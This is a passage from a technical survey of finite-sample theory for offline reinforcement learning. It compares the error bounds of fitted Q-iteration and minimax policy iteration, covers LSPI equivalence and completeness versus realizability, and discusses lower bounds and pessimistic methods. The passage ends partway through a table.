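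The rest of the argument does not depend on how the data arose. The inherent errors, the change of distribution, the accumulation over rounds and the rate N^(−1/4) all stay the same. As with FQI on a single batch, each round reuses the same data, so the proof must control the loss for every policy that could arise.

### The VC-crossing dimension

Every such policy is greedy for some function in F, so the relevant capacity includes that of the functions

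s' ↦ f(s', π(s')), with f in F and π greedy for another function g in F.

For each function, the policy divides the states into regions, one for each action, and the function follows a different part of f in each region. With two actions, the boundary between the regions lies where g's values for the actions cross.

Small differences in g can cause large changes in f(s', π(s')). Suppose the values g assigns to two actions cross many times but never differ by more than 0.001. The greedy policy π switches actions at every crossing, so if f is 0 for the first action and 10 for the second, f(s', π(s')) jumps between 0 and 10 each time. FQI avoids this problem when there are few actions, because it takes the maximum of a single function, and switching between nearly tied actions hardly changes that maximum.

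Antos and colleagues measure the complexity of the regions with a new quantity. Let F₁ be the class of functions of the state from which the algorithm picks one function per action, and consider all sets of the form

{s : f₁(s) ≥ f₂(s)}, with f₁ and f₂ in F₁.

The VC-crossing dimension V× is the VC-dimension of this collection, the largest number of points from which its sets can pick out every subset. It is at least the pseudo-dimension V₊. For a linear class, both equal the number of features. For functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, V₊ is 1 and V× is 2, because each set is the real line with at most one interval removed.

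The gap between the two dimensions can also be infinite. Antos and colleagues construct a class of smooth, increasing functions on [0, 1] whose pseudo-dimension is at most 3 but whose VC-crossing dimension is infinite. Each function has a partner that differs from it only by a tiny wave, and the waves cross zero in every possible pattern. They leave open whether Theorem 4 needs a finite V× or whether a finite pseudo-dimension would be enough.

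The capacity V in the theorem is

V = 3|A|·V₊ + |A|(|A|−1)·V×.

The second term includes a contribution from each ordered pair of actions because a greedy policy compares every action with every other. With ten features, V is 80 for two actions and 102,000 for a hundred.

### Equivalence with least-squares policy iteration

For linear classes, the new algorithm coincides with least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), by Lagoudakis and Parr (2003). LSPI alternates between estimating the current policy's Q-function with least-squares temporal differences (LSTD), by Bradtke and Barto (1996), and improving the policy greedily.

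Let F be the set of all linear combinations of features φ₁, …, φ_d. For any function g, let Πg be the function in F closest to g in the μ-weighted norm. LSTD looks for a function that one application of T^π, followed by projection back onto F, leaves unchanged:

f = ΠT^π f.

Equivalently, the Bellman error f − T^π f must be orthogonal to every feature φᵢ, meaning that their product averages to zero. On data, this gives d linear equations in d weights, which require the weighted average of φᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)·(f(sₜ, aₜ) − yₜ) to be zero for every i. The equations do not square the targets, so the variance bias does not arise.

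The equivalence follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The difference f − ΠT^π f lies in F, while ΠT^π f − T^π f is orthogonal to F, so

‖f − T^π f‖²_μ = ‖f − ΠT^π f‖²_μ + ‖ΠT^π f − T^π f‖²_μ.

The last term is the smallest value of ‖h − T^π f‖²_μ over h in F, which is exactly what the minimax objective subtracts. This leaves

max over h in F of M(f, h) = ‖f − ΠT^π f‖²_μ.

The minimax method therefore minimises the distance that LSTD sets to zero. The same proof works on data if we replace each function with the list of its values at the recorded pairs, and T^π f with the list of targets. If both methods use the same weights, they solve the same problem in every round, and the algorithm becomes LSPI.

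Antos and colleagues state that the LSTD equations always have a solution, but sometimes they have none. Suppose state u in the two-state example gives a reward of 1. The function f has the values θ and 2θ, and the projection of its update has the values θ + 0.2 and 2θ + 0.4. The distance between them is the same for every θ and never zero, so LSTD has no solution and the minimax objective has the same value for every candidate.

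Antos and colleagues did not set out to show this equivalence. In an earlier manuscript, they note only that linear classes allow a closed-form solution. They warn that the auxiliary function may double the number of parameters, but argue that the possible advantages over the least-squares approach may justify the extra effort. In the journal version, they thank Mohammad Ghavamzadeh for pointing out that the two methods give identical results in the linear case.

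Antos and colleagues conclude that Theorem 4 applies directly to LSPI, but the theorem assumes that all functions in F stay within fixed bounds, and a full linear class contains arbitrarily large functions. The guarantee therefore carries over only if imposing the bounds would not change the solution. For nonlinear classes such as neural networks, the minimax form has the practical advantage of not requiring the computation of a projection.

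### Fitted Q-iteration with continuous actions

Because V grows with the square of the number of actions, Theorem 4 gives no guarantee for continuous actions, such as motor voltages. Using a grid of actions helps only in low dimensions, because with 20 dimensions even two values per dimension give about a million combinations. Antos, Munos and Szepesvári (2007), in *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs*, address continuous actions with a modified form of FQI, again using a single trajectory. They describe their result as the first analysis of FQI and the first finite-time bound for a value-based method with continuous states and actions.

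They show that the usual maximum over actions can make learning infeasible when there are infinitely many actions. Let states and actions be the numbers 1, 2, 3, … and list all finite sets of states as S₁, S₂, S₃, …. The function Qᵢ is 1 if the action is i and the state is in Sᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The class of all Qᵢ has a pseudo-dimension of only 1, but the maximum of Qᵢ over actions is 1 exactly on Sᵢ, so the maxima can produce every pattern on any finite set of states. The regression targets could then be arbitrarily complex.

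The modified algorithm therefore searches for a good policy within a restricted class Π of policies chosen by the user. Each round has two steps:

1. Fit fₖ₊₁ by weighted least squares to the targets rₜ + γfₖ(sₜ₊₁, πₖ(sₜ₊₁)).
2. Let πₖ₊₁ be the policy in Π with the largest sum of fₖ₊₁(sₜ, π(sₜ)) over the recorded states.

The second step maximises the average value over all recorded states, whereas ordinary FQI maximises at each state separately, so a simple policy class keeps the targets from following every irregularity in fₖ. The authors also call the method a "fitted actor-critic algorithm", after methods that maintain both a policy and a value function.

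The trajectory must again be stationary and exponentially mixing, and the behaviour policy needs a density bounded away from zero. The additional assumptions are:

- A small change in the action changes rewards, transition probabilities and every function in F by at most a proportional amount (Lipschitz continuity).
- The set of possible actions has no extremely thin parts.
- Taking one uniformly random action from a state drawn from μ does not make any region of states more than Γ times as probable as under μ.
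- F and Π both have finite pseudo-dimensions, where that of Π is the sum over the coordinates of the action.

With d action dimensions, the expected loss of the greedy policy after K rounds is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most a constant times

[E₁(F, Π) + e*(F, Π) + (ln N + ln(K/δ))^((κ+1)/(4κ))/N^(1/4)]^(1/(d+1)) + γ^K.

E₁(F, Π) is the one-step error from Theorem 4, with π ranging over Π. The new term e*(F, Π) is the average value lost by choosing the best policy in Π instead of the best action in each state, for the function in F where this loss is largest. E_∞ does not appear, because FQI fits fixed targets. The constant contains C_ρ,μ, whereas Theorem 4 has its square root, because the analysis here propagates mean absolute errors.

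The exponent 1/(d+1) arises because the error must be controlled at a single action. Regression makes the error small on average over actions, but the greedy policy may choose the action where the error is largest. Lipschitz continuity limits how narrow a peak in the error can be. In one dimension, a peak of height e with slopes of 1 covers an area of e², so an average error of 0.0001 over an interval of length 1 still allows a peak of 0.01. In d dimensions, the volume under the peak is proportional to e^(d+1), so e is proportional to the volume raised to the power 1/(d+1).

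This makes the bound very weak in high dimensions. Halving its estimation term takes about 2^(4(d+1)) times as much data, which is 256 times for one action dimension, 4,096 for two and 268 million for six. The approximation errors shrink just as slowly when the user enlarges F and Π, but they can vanish in linear-quadratic control, where the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. Antos and colleagues note that the obvious choices there, quadratic value functions and linear policies, give zero error in the limit.

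## How the two sets of results relate

Theorem 2 of Munos and Szepesvári and Theorem 4 of Antos and colleagues give bounds of almost the same form, though they apply to different data and algorithms. The table compares the bounds; its last row omits constants and logarithms.

| | Theorem 2 | Theorem 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Simulator: N states from μ, M next states for every action | One trajectory of N steps under a known policy |
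| Algorithm | Fitted value iteration | Fitted policy iteration with the minimax loss |
| Error controlled in each round | TVₖ − Vₖ₊₁ | fₖ − T^πₖ fₖ |
| Approximation term | d(TF, F) | √(E_∞² + E₁²) |
| Coefficient | C_ρ,μ^(1/p), over states | √C_ρ,μ, over state-action pairs |
| Horizon factor | 2γ/(1−γ)² | 2γ/(1−γ)² |
| Estimation error | N^(−1/(2p)) + M^(−1/2) | N^(−1/4) |

The data source explains several of the differences. A log contains only one action per state, so Theorem 4 uses Q-functions and a coefficient over state-action pairs. The second column has no p because the minimax loss cancels the variance only for squared errors.

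The errors in the third row carry over from round to round differently in the two methods. Suppose one round overestimates every value by 10. In fitted value iteration, the next round's targets are then too high by 10γ. In policy iteration, the overestimate disappears, because the next round uses only the greedy policy of the previous function, and a constant shift doesn't change that policy.

In exchange, policy iteration can have a larger approximation term. When both terms use the same class F of Q-functions and the same norm, E₁ covers every function that d(TF, F) covers, because Tf is T^π f for the greedy policy π of f itself. E₁ also covers the updates of f under the greedy policies of all other functions in F, so the approximation term of Theorem 4 is at least as large as d(TF, F).

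The gap can be large. Suppose there is one state and two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and γ = 0.5. Q* then assigns the actions 2 and 1. Let F consist of Q* and a function g that assigns them 0 and 2. Both functions have a maximum of 2, so Tg = TQ* = Q* and d(TF, F) is zero. But the greedy policy of g takes the second action, and the update of Q* under this policy assigns 1.5 and 0.5, which is not in F. With uniform μ, E_∞ is 0.5 and E₁ is 1, so the approximation term of Theorem 4 is about 1.12, more than half of Vmax. The bound is loose in this example, because with unlimited data policy iteration returns Q* in the first round from either policy.

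### The common source

Both proofs use the method from Munos (2003), *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*. According to Munos and Szepesvári, the earlier work covered finite state spaces with known dynamics and relied on the one-step coefficient C_μ. The 2008 papers added continuous states, random samples and the averaged coefficient C_ρ,μ.

Munos's technique replaces T with the linear operators P^π, so that errors pass through products of such operators. Number the rounds from the end, so that e₁ is the error of the last round and e_j that of the j-th from last. Both proofs then arrive at

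loss ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) · Σ γ^(j−1) A_j|e_j| + a term for stopping after K rounds.

The operator A_j averages the error over the places an agent could reach in m + j steps, where m is random and takes each value with probability (1−γ)γ^m. The routes differ between the algorithms:

- In value iteration, the agent follows the final policy for m steps. For the remaining j steps it follows either the optimal policy or the greedy policies of successively earlier rounds.
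- In policy iteration, the agent follows the optimal policy for j or j − 1 steps, then the old or the new policy of the round in question for the rest.

The coefficient c(m + j) is a maximum over all sequences of policies, so it covers the sequences that arise in both proofs, and both end with the same average C_ρ,μ. The weights γ^(j−1) add up to at most 1/(1−γ), and multiplying this by the factor in front gives 2γ/(1−γ)². In both cases, one factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from errors accumulating over rounds. In value iteration the other comes from following the final policy, while in policy iteration it comes from turning a Bellman error into an error in a policy's value.

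The stopping term decays slowly, as γ^(K/p), but splitting it off first with the triangle inequality makes it decay as γ^K. In Theorem 4 it becomes 2γ^K·Rmax/(1−γ), which for γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1 falls below 0.1 after 51 rounds instead of 143.

### Both theorems for independent tuples

Now let the data be n independent tuples with (s, a) ∼ μ, let F be a finite class of Q-functions with values in [0, Vmax], and let p = 2. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound can then replace Pollard's inequality and the covering numbers. The first theorem turns into a statement about FQI. With probability at least 1−δ, every round satisfies

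‖fₖ − Tfₖ₋₁‖_μ ≤ d(TF, F) + Vmax·(2 ln(2|F|²/δ)/n)^(1/4).

The second becomes a statement about minimax policy iteration:

‖fₖ − T^πₖ fₖ‖_μ ≤ √(E_∞² + E₁²) + Vmax·(8 ln(2|F|³/δ)/n)^(1/4).

The cube appears because the bound must hold for every candidate, every auxiliary function and every greedy policy. A finite class has at most |F| greedy policies, so the bound does not need the VC-crossing dimension. It also does not depend on the number of rounds, just as in the analysis of FQI on one batch. Antos and colleagues' theorem contains ln(K/δ) only because they divide the failure probability among the rounds, even though their proof for a single round already covers every function that earlier rounds could have produced.

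Farahmand, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in *Regularized Fitted Q-iteration*, took the first line to this kind of data soon after. Their states are independent draws, a fixed policy chooses the actions, and each pair comes with one next state. For p = 2 their propagation bound is

‖V* − V^π_K‖_ρ ≤ 2/(1−γ)² · [γ^(K/2)·E₀ + ((1−γ)√C₁ + γ√C₂)·ε].

Here ε is the largest regression error, E₀ is the initial error in the maximum norm, and C₁ and C₂ average the m-step ratios with weights proportional to γ^m and mγ^(m−1) respectively. If no ratio exceeds C, the inner bracket is at most √C, and the main term is at most 2√C·ε/(1−γ)². This is the same factor as in Chen and Jiang's analysis of FQI.

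Under completeness, both approximation terms vanish, and Bernstein's inequality improves the exponent from 1/4 to 1/2. For a class of a million functions, δ = 0.05 and an error of 0.1·Vmax in each round, the displayed bounds require about 630,000 tuples for FQI and about 3.6 million for policy iteration. The Bernstein versions require about 32,000 for FQI and 49,000 for the minimax method with G = F.

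Chen and Jiang also change the algorithm to get from the second line to their minimax bound. They replace T^π with T, so they solve one minimax problem instead of the K problems of policy iteration. Completeness then concerns only the |F| functions Tf, whereas in policy iteration it concerns the updates of every f under every greedy policy, which can be up to |F|² functions.

With this change, the telescoping bound also applies, with its single factor of 1/(1−γ). That bound depends on the error f − Tf, in which the policy is greedy for f. In policy iteration, πₖ is greedy for the previous function. The error under πₖ therefore equals fₖ − Tfₖ only if πₖ is also greedy for fₖ, so policy iteration gets the better horizon factor once its policy stops changing.

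### One-sixth or one-quarter

Chen and Jiang write that both 2008 papers obtain an error rate of n^(−1/4), but Munos and Szepesvári give n^(−1/6) for p = 2. The rates probably differ because n stands for different quantities, although Chen and Jiang do not define it for the older work.

The estimation error in Theorem 2 falls like N^(−1/4) in the number of base states N, provided that M grows fast enough. The other rate, n^(−1/6), is in terms of all simulator calls per action, n = N·M. The two rates agree because n grows like N^(3/2) under the best division of this budget. For instance, with 10,000 base states and 100 next states for each action, there are a million calls per action, and the error is of order 10,000^(−1/4) = 1,000,000^(−1/6) = 0.1. Theorem 4 has no such ambiguity, since each step of a trajectory supplies one next state.

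For batch data, it is fair to count all transitions, because each recorded transition takes effort to collect. The next table uses this count and shows the exponent of the rate and the number of samples needed for an error of 0.1, omitting constants, logarithms and the horizon.

| Technique | State values, M next states | Action values, one next state |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding or Pollard | 1/6: 10⁶ samples | 1/4: 10⁴ samples |
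| Refined regression bounds | 1/4: 10⁴ samples | 1/2: 10² samples |

For an error of 0.01, the three numbers become 10¹², 10⁸ and 10⁴. These are not realistic sample sizes, because the constants can add many orders of magnitude, but their ratios show how much the exponent matters.

Murphy's (2005) earlier analysis of FQI for problems with a fixed number of steps and independent trajectories also belongs in the upper right cell. Munos and Szepesvári report that the required sample size is proportional to 1/ε⁴, which corresponds to an error of order n^(−1/4). The sample size also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

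The exponent 1/4 comes from the older proof technique, not from reinforcement learning. When Antos and colleagues set γ = 0 and allow only one action, their problem becomes ordinary regression with dependent data. Their corollary for this case still bounds the norm of the error only at the rate N^(−1/4), apart from the approximation error, although regression theory already had N^(−1/2) for independent data.

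### What the 2008 papers foresaw

Both teams expected the step from the upper row of the table to the lower, and Munos and Szepesvári also suggested the move to action values. Together, the two changes lead from 1/6 to 1/2. Antos and colleagues expected the faster rate to multiply the approximation error by 1 + α for some α > 0.

Chen and Jiang's general bound for FQI fits this prediction, although they write it differently. With b for the inherent Bellman error in the squared norm and u for Vmax²·ln(|F|²/δ)/n, the bound on the regression error contains √b, √(56u/3) and the mixed term (32ub)^(1/4). The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means splits the mixed term, and the total is at most

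(1 + α)√b + (4.3 + 1.4/α)√u for every α > 0.

For example, with α = 0.5 this is 1.5√b + 7.1√u. A smaller α brings the approximation term closer to the true approximation error but increases the sampling term.

Another suggestion in both papers was penalised estimation, which lets the data determine how complex the fitted function may be. Farahmand and colleagues carried it out for FQI. Each round minimises the average squared error plus λ times a penalty for roughness. They use a reproducing-kernel Hilbert space, a space of smooth functions in which the solution is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the data points. If the space contains the update of each iterate, the kernel has smoothness s and the state has d dimensions, the best λ gives a squared regression error of order

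n^(−1/(1+d/s)),

where n is the number of fresh samples per round. With d = 2 and s = 4, the norm of the error falls like n^(−1/3), between the 1/4 and the 1/2 of the table. The exponent approaches 1/2 as s grows. The best λ depends on the unknown target, so they propose to try a grid of values and compare the results on new samples.

Reusing one batch would make better use of the data, but it takes more computation. A direct solution takes time proportional to the cube of the number of samples in a round. With K rounds, one inversion for the full batch therefore takes K² times as long as K inversions for separate parts, or 100 times as long for ten rounds.

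Chen and Jiang do not claim to be the first to prove the fast rate for FQI. They cite similar results in Farahmand's *Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos (2012), and Farahmand, Ghavamzadeh, Szepesvári and Mannor (2016). The 2012 paper, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (LSPI), belongs to the second line. Antos and colleagues had found the minimax loss attractive partly because LSTD, the evaluation step of LSPI, does not minimise an empirical loss, so the standard statistical tools do not apply to it directly. The 2016 paper, *Regularized Policy Iteration with Nonparametric Function Spaces*, extends the use of penalties to policy iteration.

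These results also mean that the 2019 analysis was only partly new. For linear classes, the minimax method and LSTD give the same solution, so any guarantee for LSPI carries over to the linear case of minimax policy iteration. Chen and Jiang's fast rate for the minimax method covers arbitrary finite classes, and it applies to the operator T instead of a sequence of policies. Two years later, Duan, Jin and Li extended it to infinite classes using local complexity measures, a form of the localisation that Antos and colleagues had suggested as one way to get better rates.

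## Weaker assumptions on the function class and on the data

All these guarantees require the function class to be at least approximately complete and the data to cover many policies, including bad ones. Both conditions depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so a learner can hardly check them. Work since 2019 has shown when a learner can do without one of these conditions, and what the drawbacks are.

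### How fitted Q-iteration diverges

FQI can diverge without completeness even with unlimited data, as the two-state example from the second section shows. Jiang and Xie take this result from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996). F again consists of the functions V(u) = θ, V(v) = 2θ, but θ can now be any real number. There are no rewards, the data are uniform and γ = 0.9.

The other conditions are ideal: F is realizable with θ = 0, and C is at most 2. But both states lead to v, so the target is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ at each of them, and the least-squares fit in F has the parameter

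(1.8θ + 2 × 1.8θ)/5 = 1.08θ.

Each round of FQI multiplies θ by 1.08, so θ grows from 1 to about 10 after 30 rounds and about 100 after 60. If F has an upper limit on θ, FQI ends up at that limit.

The minimax method with G = F still finds the right answer. Its objective is the squared distance between f and the least-squares fit to f's own targets,

((θ − 1.08θ)² + (2θ − 2.16θ)²)/2 = 0.016θ²,

which has its only minimum at θ = 0. However, the squared Bellman error is 0.34θ², about 21 times as large, so the objective makes bad candidates look much better than they are. At γ = 5/6 it is zero for every θ. The method's success at γ = 0.9 therefore does not reflect any general guarantee.

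Every update Tf takes the same value at both states, but F here lacks the constant functions. Adding them makes F complete, and FQI then multiplies the distance to the true values by 0.9 in each round.

### State aggregation and bisimulation

State aggregation illustrates how much stronger completeness is than realizability. If F contains all functions that are constant on given groups of states, realizability only requires states in the same group to have equal optimal values, whereas completeness requires them to have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving into each group, which makes the grouping a bisimulation.

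A bisimulation is enough because, when f is constant on groups, Tf depends only on these rewards and probabilities. For the converse, Chen and Jiang construct a function f in the class for which Tf is outside the class. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are in the same group.

- If their rewards differ for some action, take f = 0. Its update is the reward function, which is not constant on the group.
- If only their transitions differ, let f be Vmax on the groups that s₁ enters more often than s₂, and zero elsewhere. If s₁ enters these groups with probability 0.7 and s₂ with probability 0.5, the updates differ by 0.2γVmax.

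A grouping of states can be realizable without being a bisimulation. With γ = 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the process has the same value as one that gives no reward and leads to a reward of 1 one step later. Merging them preserves Q* but breaks completeness.

Completeness can also hold when the dynamics are complicated. Jiang and Xie point out that if all rewards are zero, merging all states into one group is a bisimulation, whatever the transitions. Splitting that group enlarges F and usually breaks completeness.

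### Completeness from a class of models

A learner that starts from a class of candidate MDPs needs only realizability. Let 𝓜 be a finite class that contains the true MDP. In their Corollary 6, Chen and Jiang build both function classes for the minimax method from it:

- F contains the optimal Q-function of every MDP in 𝓜.
- G contains the update of every function in F under every MDP in 𝓜.

Since the true MDP is in 𝓜, F contains Q* and G contains Tf for every f in F. G has at most |𝓜|² functions, so ln|G| is at most 2 ln|𝓜|. The minimax guarantee then gives

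n = O(C·ln(|𝓜|/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)⁴)),

and the telescoping bound improves the last factor to (1−γ)².

The learner can also fit the transition probabilities by maximum likelihood. According to Jiang and Xie, the squared distance between the fitted and true next-state distributions, averaged over μ, is then at most of order ln(|𝓜|/δ)/n. At each state-action pair, the Bellman error of the fitted model's value function is at most γVmax times the (unsquared) distance at that pair.

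The disadvantage is that ln|𝓜| can be far larger than the logarithm of the size of a suitable class of value functions. If the states are camera images, a model has to predict the whole next image, while a value function predicts a single number.

### Realizability and concentrability are not enough

Chen and Jiang conjectured that no algorithm can succeed with realizability and a small C alone if it can access states only through the values that the candidate functions assign to them. Their results show why this was hard to prove. A lower bound needs a family of MDPs 𝓜 with large ln|𝓜|, because a learner could otherwise use the family as its model class and succeed. It also needs a large state space, because merging states solves problems with few states.

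Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) gave the proof in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and it covers all algorithms, including those that can identify states. For any number of states S ≥ 9 and any γ between 1/2 and 1, there is a family of two-action MDPs, a class F of two functions and a data distribution with C ≤ 16. Any algorithm with fewer than c·S^(1/3) samples loses at least c'/(1−γ) on some MDP in the family, where c and c' are constants. With 10³⁰ states, S^(1/3) is 10 billion, while ln|F| is only 0.7. The bound holds even though F contains the Q-function of every policy, a much stronger condition than realizability.

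The proof relies on what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage: the data include states that no policy can reach. A simplified problem with three steps shows how this can mislead a learner. At the start, a safe action pays 0.5 and ends the process, while a risky action leads to a random state in a middle layer of N states. Some of these states are "planted", and the risky action leads only to them. From the middle layer the process moves to X, Y or Z and ends. X pays 1 and Y pays 0. There is no discounting, and the learner does not know which of two worlds it is in:

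| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted states | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| From a planted state | X with probability 1/3, otherwise Y | X with probability 2/3, otherwise Y |
| From an unplanted state | always Z | Z with probability 2/3, otherwise Y |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |

Every middle state has value 1/3 in World 1 and 2/3 in World 2. F therefore needs only two functions to be realizable, and neither contains any information about which states are planted. The data cover the start, the whole middle layer, X and Y, but need not cover Z because no policy reaches it. C stays bounded however large N is.

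The agent should choose the risky action only in World 2. But in both worlds, a random middle state leads to X with probability 1/6, to Y with probability 1/3 and to Z with probability 1/2. The learner can tell the worlds apart only when a middle state occurs at least twice in the data, for example once as the result of the risky action and once as the start of a transition. This is unlikely until n is of order √N.

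Completeness would rule out this example. In World 1, the update of World 2's value function is 1/3 at planted states and 1 at unplanted ones, so a complete class would have to encode the hidden division. The number of possible divisions is exponential in N, so ln|𝓜| is of order N and the guarantee for model classes does not help.

One might object that real data come from policies and cannot contain unreachable states. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for mixtures of admissible distributions. The required number of samples is then at least of order

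min(S^(1/3)/(ln S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ))),

for any chosen limit C ≥ 64 on the concentrability coefficient. In this construction, policies can reach the states in question at some time steps but not at others. The bound is weak for moderate C, since 2^(C/32) is only 1,024 at C = 320, but it still rules out a polynomial guarantee.

Earlier lower bounds assumed weaker coverage, so missing data could explain the failure. Large margins between actions do not help either, since the margins of Q* stay above a constant in the first theorem.

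### A tournament between value functions

Realizability is sufficient under a stronger coverage condition. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* assumes that every action has a reasonable probability in every state and that the one-step coefficient C_μ is small. The second assumption applies to transitions from all states, including unreachable ones. In the example above, unplanted states lead to Z, so the data would have to include Z, and the reward there would immediately show which world the data came from.

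The method relies on the fact that FQI with a realizable class works if the class consists of the functions that are constant on each group of state-action pairs. Regression then only averages the targets within each group, so each round is still a contraction in the maximum norm, with Q* as its only fixed point.

A general class F is not constant on groups, and grouping the pairs on which all functions in F agree could produce a number of groups exponential in |F|. The tournament compares only two functions at a time:

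1. Round the values of each function to a grid.
2. For each f and f' in F, group the state-action pairs on which both rounded functions are constant.
3. Average the targets r + γV_f(s') within each group, and let E(f; f') be the root mean square difference between f and these averages on the data.
4. Return the function f with the smallest maximum of E(f; f') over all f'.

Q* has almost no error in any of its comparisons. Any function far from Q* has a large error when it is compared with Q*, because the grouping used in that comparison can represent Q*. Comparisons between two wrong functions may give meaningless results, but they cannot eliminate Q*.

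The guarantee requires

n = Õ(C²·ln(|F|/δ)/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸)),

where C is now C_μ divided by the smallest probability of any action given the state, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. For the combination lock with uniform data, this C is again 42. With a million functions, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives 3 × 10¹⁶ samples without constants, compared with 7 × 10⁸ for FQI with a complete class.

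The loss falls only as n^(−1/4) because the grid has to become finer as ε shrinks. In this example the grid allows up to about 10¹⁰ groups.

The tournament must compare every pair of functions, which is impractical for large classes. It is more useful for choosing among the results of a few training runs. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the computation for m candidates and n transitions as order m²n, or about 4 × 10⁸ steps for 20 candidates and a million transitions.

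### Reweighting the regression

Recent work on fitted Q-evaluation avoids assuming completeness by changing the weights in the regression. Fitted Q-evaluation is the version of FQI that estimates the Q-function of a fixed policy π, using π's action in place of the maximum.

The regression in fitted Q-evaluation projects onto F in the μ-weighted norm, but the operator T^π need not be a contraction in that norm. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) addresses this mismatch by weighting each data point by d/μ, where d is the discounted occupancy of π when it starts from recorded states and the discount is some β between γ² and 1.

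By definition, d is 1−β times the start distribution plus β times the distribution one step after d. The distribution one step later is therefore at most d/β everywhere, so T^π multiplies distances in the d-weighted norm by at most γ/√β. If F is convex, projection in the same norm cannot increase distances. With β = γ, each round then multiplies distances by at most √γ, which is about 0.95 for γ = 0.9.

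In the two-state example, d gives u a probability of 0.05 and v a probability of 0.95, so the weights are 0.1 and 1.9. The next parameter is then

1.8θ·(0.05 + 2 × 0.95)/(0.05 + 4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.91θ,

and the iteration converges to zero where unweighted FQI diverges.

In practice, the learner has to estimate the weights. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) does this by applying the occupancy recursion repeatedly and fitting a density ratio in each round. An exact round reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true ratio by a factor of γ, and the fit uses the same divergence, so the class of ratios only has to contain the true one. With adequate coverage, a class that contains Q^π and another that contains the true ratio are then enough for consistent estimates.

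This is consistent with the lower bound. In the three-step example, an occupancy that starts from recorded states includes Z, where there are no data, so the weights do not exist.

In a simulated pole-balancing task with 25,000 transitions per dataset, estimated weights reduced the mean error in the policy's value from 6.00 to 5.15 and gave a better result on 44 of 50 datasets. The gain is modest, and the theory covers only the evaluation of a given policy. Choosing the best of many policies this way would require estimated weights and sufficient coverage for each one.

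*Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (Morimura, 2026) instead corrects a finished value estimate. The method uses a small sample from the target policy to predict the estimate's errors, groups states by predicted error and adds a correction to each group. The original estimate can come from any function class, but if the error model learns from temporal differences, the bound includes an inherent Bellman error for functions of the predicted error.

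### Covering a single policy

Single-policy concentrability requires the data to cover only one comparison policy π_c, usually an optimal one. Its coefficient C_c is the largest ratio of π_c's discounted occupancy to μ.

A problem with one state shows why the methods considered so far need data that cover more than the best action. Suppose one action has a mean reward of 0.6 and occurs 10,000 times in the data. Another 100 actions each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and each occurs once. Almost certainly, at least one of these 100 gave a reward of 1 and so has the highest average in the data, but choosing it loses 0.5 in expected reward. The data cover the best action almost perfectly, with a coefficient of 1.01, but the coefficient for each of the other actions is 10,100.

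A pessimistic learner compares lower confidence limits instead of averages. The limit for a bad action observed only once is close to zero, so the learner chooses the well-tested action.

In an MDP, pessimism removes the term of the telescoping bound that measures how much f overestimates the learned policy's value. If the estimate is a valid lower bound on that value, this term cannot be positive, so the data need not cover the learned policy.

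Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtain such limits without estimating the uncertainty at each state. As Jiang and Xie present the method, the learner keeps, for each policy π in a class Π, all functions in F whose minimax objective for T^π is below a threshold. With high probability, Q^π is among them. Let L(π) be the lowest return that any remaining function predicts for π from the start distribution. Then L(π) ≤ v^π for every π, and the learner chooses the policy π̂ with the highest L(π). It follows that

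v^π_c − v^π̂ ≤ v^π_c − L(π̂) ≤ v^π_c − L(π_c).

The right-hand side no longer involves π̂. By the telescoping identity it is at most √C_c/(1−γ) times the Bellman error of the function that attains L(π_c), and that function has a small error under μ because it passed the threshold. The sample complexity is

n = O(C_c·ln(|F||Π|/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)²)).

If the data do not cover an optimal policy, the bound still holds for any other policy in Π that they do cover.

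The guarantee requires F to contain Q^π for every π in Π and to be complete under T^π_c. Methods that subtract a penalty at each state-action pair need a stronger assumption, because F must contain the update of the penalised function even when that function lies outside F. Xie and colleagues also improve on the sample complexity of such a method by a factor of order d when the functions are linear in d features and there are few actions.

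The drawback is computation, because a direct implementation has to solve a constrained minimax problem for every policy in Π. A version that needs less computation alternates between finding the lowest function for the current policy and shifting the policy gradually towards actions with high scores. After K rounds, the gradual shift adds an error of order Vmax/(1−γ)·√(ln|A|/K). For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and two actions, K is about 7,000, ignoring constants. The policy also depends on the functions from all previous rounds.

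Each round is a convex quadratic program if F is linear. For neural networks, Jiang and Xie say the minimax step is difficult to implement, and practical versions replace it with ordinary temporal-difference updates. The guarantee does not apply to these updates.

### Complete classes with partial coverage

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that earlier work had relaxed either the data assumption or the completeness assumption, but not both. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) resolve an open question by proving that, even with completeness, covering an optimal policy is not enough when F contains Q* but not the Q-functions of other policies.

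Their hard instance has three decision stages. At the start, the agent chooses u or v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B, and the other pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. States in A lead to s_A and states in B to s_B, without reward. There the agent chooses among x, y and z:

| Action | Reward at s_A | Reward at s_B |
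|---|---|---|
| The safe one of x and y | 1 | 0 |
| The harmful one of x and y | −2 | −2 |
| z | 0 | 1 |

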